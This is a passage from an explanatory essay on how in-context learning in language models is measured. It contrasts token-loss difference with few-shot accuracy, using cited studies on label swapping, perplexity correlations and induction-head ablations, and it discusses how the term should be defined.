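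With unrelated labels, small models lost more accuracy than large ones, and extra examples helped the large models more. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters performed at about chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model performed well above it. On several easier tasks, even small models beat chance.

Later tests of swapped labels have mostly given similar results for smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks and found that the rate of correct answers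 under the swapped meanings was exactly zero. Random guesses would sometimes match swapped labels, so his criterion must be stricter than ordinary accuracy, and his figure is not directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues. His models are too small to show how the largest models of 2025 and 2026 would behave.

Smaller models can still learn some tasks from examples, despite their failure on swapped labels. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, Llama-3-8B scored over 90% on two tasks with the labels "Foo" and "Bar". Small models seem to have particular trouble when the examples contradict what they learned in training.

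### Does a constant difference mean a constant mechanism?

Olsson and colleagues argue that, given the similarities between small and large models, the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism produces in-context learning in both. The constant token-loss difference fits this view. They suggest the difference may be constant because the information a model gains from context overlaps little with what it could know from training. For example, knowing more about the world does not help a model guess the surname of a new character in a novel. Once the name has appeared, a small model may copy it about as well as a large one, so both gain the same amount.

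The other possibility they consider is that larger models get better at using context, but the remaining gains get harder to achieve. They call it a mystery why these two effects would cancel so exactly.

A constant total could also conceal a change in what produces it. In the earlier invented example, the share of copyable tokens rose from 15% to 35%, and copying produced the whole difference of 0.50 nats. Suppose a larger model has a loss of 0.5 on copyable tokens at both positions, and a loss on the rest that falls from 2.80 to 2.74 as it reads. Then:

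copying: 0.20 × (2.80 − 0.50) = 0.46 nats

better prediction of other tokens: 0.65 × 0.06 ≈ 0.04 nats

token-loss difference ≈ 0.50 nats

The two models have the same token-loss difference, but the second gets some of it from a source that the first lacks.

An improvement in few-shot ability would be even harder to detect. If few-shot answers make up 0.5% of late positions, as assumed earlier, a larger model that made the right answers 7.4 times as probable would add only 0.01 nats to the token-loss difference. The difference could therefore stay near 0.4 even if few-shot performance improved greatly.

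*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out a similar ambiguity in plots of loss against token position. If the curve flattens, the distant text may be useless for the prediction, or the model may be unable to use it. We can't tell which from the loss curve alone, just as we can't tell from equal drops in loss that two models use the same method.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are more informative because they test the heads directly. On few-shot tasks, the gap between the effects of ablating function-vector heads and ablating induction heads widened as models grew. For the token-loss difference, a useful next step would be to compute Şahin and colleagues' restricted version, which leaves out induction-predictable positions, for ordinary models of many sizes. If the restricted difference grew with size while the full one stayed near 0.4 nats, larger models would be getting more of their gain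 from something other than literal copying.

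## Can either measure stand for in-context learning as a whole?

Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy each leave out much of what a model does with its prompt. Olsson and colleagues justified studying loss partly by saying that it correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. If the correlation were close, a researcher could measure only loss and estimate few-shot ability from it.

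Later studies have tested the link, but with different kinds of loss. Overall loss is the average over every token in a set of texts. Answer loss is the average over only the tokens of the right answers. The token-loss difference is neither of these, because it compares two positions. Many of the studies report perplexity instead of loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that guesses evenly among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10, or a loss of 2.30 nats.

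### Overall loss and few-shot scores

In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained Korean language models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on one kind of text. They measured every model's perplexity on the same 70,000 passages, 10,000 of each kind, and then tested the models on few-shot tasks.

| Training text | Overall perplexity | Film-review sentiment (accuracy, 70 examples) | Reading comprehension (F1, 4 examples) | News topics (F1, 70 examples) |
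|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 69.3 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Comments | 225 | 79.8 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Five public datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 50.7 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Encyclopedias | 549 | 53.8 | 11.9 | 28.0 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that gives credit for partly correct answers or balances errors across classes. Always giving the most common label would score 50.4 on sentiment and 8.3 on news topics.

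The model trained on online communities had the second-lowest perplexity but did little better than that on either task. The model trained on five public datasets beat it on all three tasks, despite a loss 0.28 nats higher. Ranking the seven models by perplexity and by score gives a rank correlation of 0.68 for sentiment, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.07 for news topics, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

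Overall perplexity also didn't show that examples could lower a model's score. On news topics, the online-communities model's score fell from 38.1 with no examples to 11.0 with 70, while the blog model's rose from 49.3 to 60.7.

The mix of test passages explains some of the mismatch. The public-datasets model predicted news and encyclopedia text better than the online-communities model did, but it was very bad at predicting comments, which raised its overall perplexity. With a different mix, the models would have ranked differently. Any average over texts has this problem, including the token-loss difference.

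Within a single training run, perplexity and few-shot scores were much more closely linked. As a model trained on the whole collection, its perplexity fell and its few-shot scores rose. This fits what Olsson and colleagues said about loss and tasks, but it doesn't mean that we can use loss to rank models trained on different data.

Models with the same loss can also differ in few-shot ability. Xie et al. (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained models on a small synthetic dataset and found that larger ones did better at in-context learning even when they had the same training loss.

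### Perplexity in long texts

Researchers who extend models to longer texts have run into a similar problem. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying only details of the architecture. They then trained each model further on texts of about 64,000 tokens and tested it on HELMET, a benchmark that includes few-shot tasks, question answering and ranking documents by relevance. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 on inputs of about 32,000 tokens.

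Loss at the end of the first stage of training accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the long-text stage for only 6%. Bertsch and colleagues also measured a form of answer loss on 16 ordinary benchmarks before the long-text stage, and it accounted for 17%. The number of architectural features a model had, out of four that included sharing keys and values between attention heads, accounted for 67%.

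These percentages are low partly because the models had similar losses, which left little variation to predict from. Loss would probably be a better predictor in a comparison between a very poor model and a very good one. But a researcher choosing between two similar models needs a measure that works when losses are this close.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity on short texts consistently goes with better performance on short tasks. On long texts, several teams found no such correlation across different models, but researchers did find one when they compared methods of extending the context of a single model, Llama 2 7B. The results from Bertsch and colleagues suggest that similar training does not guarantee this correlation, since their models also shared training data.

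A measure called LongPPL works better because it leaves out most of the text. It counts only tokens that a reference model predicts easily with the full text but much less easily with only the nearby text. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the reference model's loss on such a token has to be below 2 nats with the full text, and "nearby" means 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 long documents qualified. If a model improved by 2 nats on every one of them and stayed the same elsewhere, its overall loss would fall by:

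0.0142 × 2 ≈ 0.028 nats

An improvement that small would be easy to miss. Bertsch and colleagues found that LongPPL correlated closely with their long-context benchmarks, but overall loss did not.

Distant text helps with far more than 1.42% of tokens, but usually only a little. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting tested. Overall loss combines these many small gains with the few large ones, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

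### Answer loss and right answers

Answer loss avoids much of this dilution. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), Llama 2 7B was tested on arithmetic in texts longer than any it had seen in training. A method of rescaling token positions cut its overall perplexity at 16,384 tokens from over 100 to about 15. But its perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would have gotten by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

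Even so, a lower answer loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. Suppose two models each choose between two labels (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Probability of the right label | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.51 on every query | 0.67 nats | 100% |
| Confident | 0.90 on 80% of queries, 0.40 on the rest | 0.27 nats | 80% |

The confident model has a much lower loss but makes more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a more extreme case, in which a model makes a confident mistake on an input while its average loss on that input comes arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen because one wrong token adds very little to the average loss over a long sequence. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 once in 10,000 tokens and predicts the rest perfectly, its average loss is about 0.0007 nats.

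None of these studies measured the token-loss difference, so they can't show directly how well it predicts few-shot accuracy. It is probably a worse predictor than overall loss, because it cancels any improvement that early and late positions share. Kapl and colleagues found that the difference fell while few-shot scores rose.

### What few-shot accuracy mixes together

Few-shot accuracy counts every correct answer as a success, however the model reached it. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. A model could get the right label because it learned to judge reviews in training, and use the examples only to see which two words to choose between. It could also repeat a label from the prompt and happen to be right, or it could work out from the examples which kinds of review get which label.

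Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels barely lowers accuracy, and Liu (2026) replicated this in *In-Context Fixation*. This means the model can't be relying much on how the labels match the reviews. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, note that in such cases a model may often recover a task it learned in training instead of learning anything new. Pan and colleagues (2023) likewise distinguished recognising a task from learning one.

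Suppose a model classifying reviews scores 40% without examples, 78% with randomly labelled examples and 82% with correctly labelled ones. Correctly labelled examples add 42 points, but randomly labelled ones already add 38. The remaining 4 points show only how much the model gained from correct pairs of reviews and labels on a task it could mostly do already, not how well it can learn a rule. If the labels were "foo" and "bar", random labels would leave the model guessing, and any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the correct pairs.

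Random labels do little harm as long as they come from the right set. Liu tested what happens when they don't, using six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to between 0 and 12%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on these descriptions was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. The same model scored 86% with balanced labels. The comparison is less informative for three of the smaller models, which scored 51 to 56% with balanced labels.

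Liu also gave each example one of five labels at random: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb". The four models tested assigned these five words a combined 42 to 67% of the probability for the next token, and assigned "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a list of permitted answers, whatever the words mean.

The models could still recognise a dog. Liu decoded the intermediate vectors of Llama-3.2-1B as if they were final predictions. When every example was labelled "cat", the right answer was ahead almost every time in layers 9 to 11 but never by layer 14. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a correctly labelled prompt raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, about the same as with the correct labels. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would see a failure, although the information needed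 for the right answer was present partway through the model.

Whether this is a failure of in-context learning depends on what the examples were supposed to teach. If every answer in a prompt is "cat", it is reasonable to infer the rule "always answer 'cat'". Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for that rule, but argues that a model that reasons about the likely task should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative and go back to "dog". This is disputable, because a person who had seen eight descriptions labelled "vex", "orb" and so on might well also answer with one of those words. Such an answer counts as wrong under the accuracy measure because the researcher has already decided what the task is.

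Researchers can separate these sources of success to some extent by changing the test:

| Possible source of a right answer | Test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from training | Give an instruction and no examples |
| Knowing the format and the possible labels | Give examples with random labels |
| Repeating a label from the prompt | Leave the right answer out of the examples |
| Learning a new rule | Use an arbitrary rule that training could not have taught |

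The effects don't simply add up to a model's total accuracy, since one source can substitute for another. Each test can also introduce its own bias. For instance, leaving out the right answer helped the HAPAX models partly because they had learned not to repeat. Ren and colleagues' arbitrary word-pair rules come closest to isolating new learning.

### The choice of tasks

Few-shot accuracy also depends on which tasks a researcher averages over. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the model trained on a question-and-answer site was close to the baseline on sentiment and news topics but was the best of the seven models at translating Korean into English. It scored 6.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 3.8 for the blog model. About 2.5% of the site's text was Korean questions about English, which often included pairs of translated sentences. This model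 would look like a good few-shot learner on a benchmark of translation tasks and a poor one on a benchmark of classification tasks.

But training on related text doesn't guarantee success. The encyclopedia model was trained on Korean Wikipedia, yet it did badly on a reading comprehension task whose passages came from the same source. A model trained on both the encyclopedias and the question-and-answer site scored 61.0 on that task, while models trained on only one of them scored 11.9 and 19.0. Shin and colleagues connect this to the idea that a model learns to use examples by having to predict many different kinds of text.

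Lampinen and colleagues describe several other uses of the prompt that don't involve worked examples. In one study, beginning a prompt with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase" gave better translations than a simple few-shot prompt. In another, Agarwal and colleagues gave models problems without the solutions, and this alone improved performance substantially. Models can also continue a series of numbers that combines a trend with a seasonal pattern, where there is no clear division between inputs and outputs.

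Ordinary reading also relies on context. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy, but it would refer to the suitcase if the last word were "small". To work out which is meant, a model has to combine information from several parts of the sentence. A few-shot test would measure this ability only if someone turned it into a task.

### What should "in-context learning" mean?

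Olsson and colleagues prefer the general measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They also argue that better prediction from context makes the more striking abilities possible, such as following instructions. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) offer theoretical support, arguing that a model trained to predict the next token must adapt to context whenever its training sequences come from different sources, because earlier tokens help to identify the source. On this view, in-context learning is a fall in loss that follows from the training objective, and few-shot learning is one result of it.

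In-context learning can be a general concept without being measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", an example from Lampinen and colleagues, a model needs the earlier word "boys" to expect "feed" instead of "feeds". It can do this equally well at the start and the end of a long document, so the ability adds almost nothing to the token-loss difference. The measure doesn't require choosing tasks, but it does require choosing documents, and that choice affects the result in much the same way.

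Yin and Steinhardt want to keep "in-context learning" for few-shot learning because most researchers use it that way. *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a 2026 review, still defines the term as performing a new task after seeing just a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt's best argument is that two names would make a past mistake harder to repeat. Researchers measured how induction heads affect the prediction of later tokens, and others took the result as an explanation of few-shot learning.

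A separate name clears up the confusion between the measures, but few-shot accuracy still isn't a pure measure of learning, because much of it can come from recognising a familiar task. The narrow definition also excludes zero-shot prompts with an instruction, which Brown and colleagues originally included and which are now a very common way to use a language model.

Lampinen and colleagues propose treating in-context learning as a family of abilities. They count any situation in which context "non-trivially" lowers loss. More precisely, the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence must do better than the best one that sees only the current item and its position:

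loss(current item and position only) > loss(whole sequence so far)

Unlike the token-loss difference, this comparison also counts what a predictor gains from the first 49 tokens.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that different forms of in-context learning may share circuits or interfere with each other. They cite Davidson and colleagues (2025), who looked for function-vector heads using prompts with either instructions or examples. The two kinds of prompt identified mostly different heads, with some overlap. A researcher who studied only few-shot prompts would miss both the overlap and the differences.

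Lampinen and colleagues admit that the definition may seem to cover almost everything a language model does, and so make the term vacuous. They answer with a series of cases. If a prompt defines a new word and the model then uses the definition to answer questions, most people would agree that it has learned something. It is then a small step to say the same of a model that reads about unfamiliar people and works out whom a pronoun refers to.

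This is a fair defence of the word "learning" in those cases, but not in every case the definition includes. They acknowledge that even a model that only counts short word sequences would have some basic in-context adaptation. They therefore recommend asking how far an ability generalises: whether the model can learn something that wasn't in its training, learn the same thing from an instruction as from examples, and apply it in a new way. For instance, a model that learned a rule from whole numbers might or might not be able to apply it to fractions. These questions separate the interesting cases from the trivial ones better than the definition does.

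*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to a given context and learn from it. It mainly argues that later definitions became tied to transformers trained on next-token prediction, although other kinds of network can also adapt to context. But it also describes pretraining itself as in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context. This removes the usual distinction between learning from a prompt and changing the weights. That distinction is useful for studying which parts of a trained model are responsible for in-context learning, because ablation tests a model whose weights are fixed.

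Lampinen and colleagues agree that the boundary between these timescales is somewhat arbitrary, because some recent methods update a model's weights while it works on a test question. But they point out that transformers generalise differently from information in the prompt than from information in the weights. As long as that is true, there is a practical reason to have different words for them.

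### Is the dispute only about words?

Part of the disagreement between Olsson et al. and Yin and Steinhardt is about terminology. They could accept all the same ablation results and still use "in-context learning" differently. If they replaced the term everywhere with "token-loss difference" or "few-shot accuracy", much of the apparent contradiction between their papers would disappear.

Some disagreements about facts would remain, such as whether few-shot learning and ordinary prediction use the same circuits, and whether training one ability helps the other. If the two shared most of their circuits, the broad use of the term would be natural, and results about one would be a reasonable guide to the other. The HAPAX models are evidence against a tight connection, at least between copying and abstractive tasks. The heads that serve both instructions and examples are evidence of some sharing.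 Researchers also disagree about what is worth explaining, which no experiment can settle. Those interested in how models process long documents have good reason to study loss, while those interested in how people can give a model a new task have good reason to study examples and instructions.

A claim about in-context learning becomes testable when it names the measure, the model and the stage of training. Take the sentence "Induction heads drive in-context learning." One testable version is:

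*In Pythia 6.9B at the end of training, removing the top 5% of heads by induction score, while skipping any in the top 2% by function-vector score, lowers few-shot accuracy with ten examples more than removing the same number of random heads does.*

Yin and Steinhardt's results count against this version, since they found that both removals had about the same small effect in models of this size. Changing "few-shot accuracy" to "token-loss difference" makes a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Changing "Pythia 6.9B" to the 70-million-parameter Pythia also matters, because induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in that model. Whether the claim holds "after 4,000 steps" instead of "at the end of training" is an open question, since Yin and Steinhardt ablated only fully trained models.
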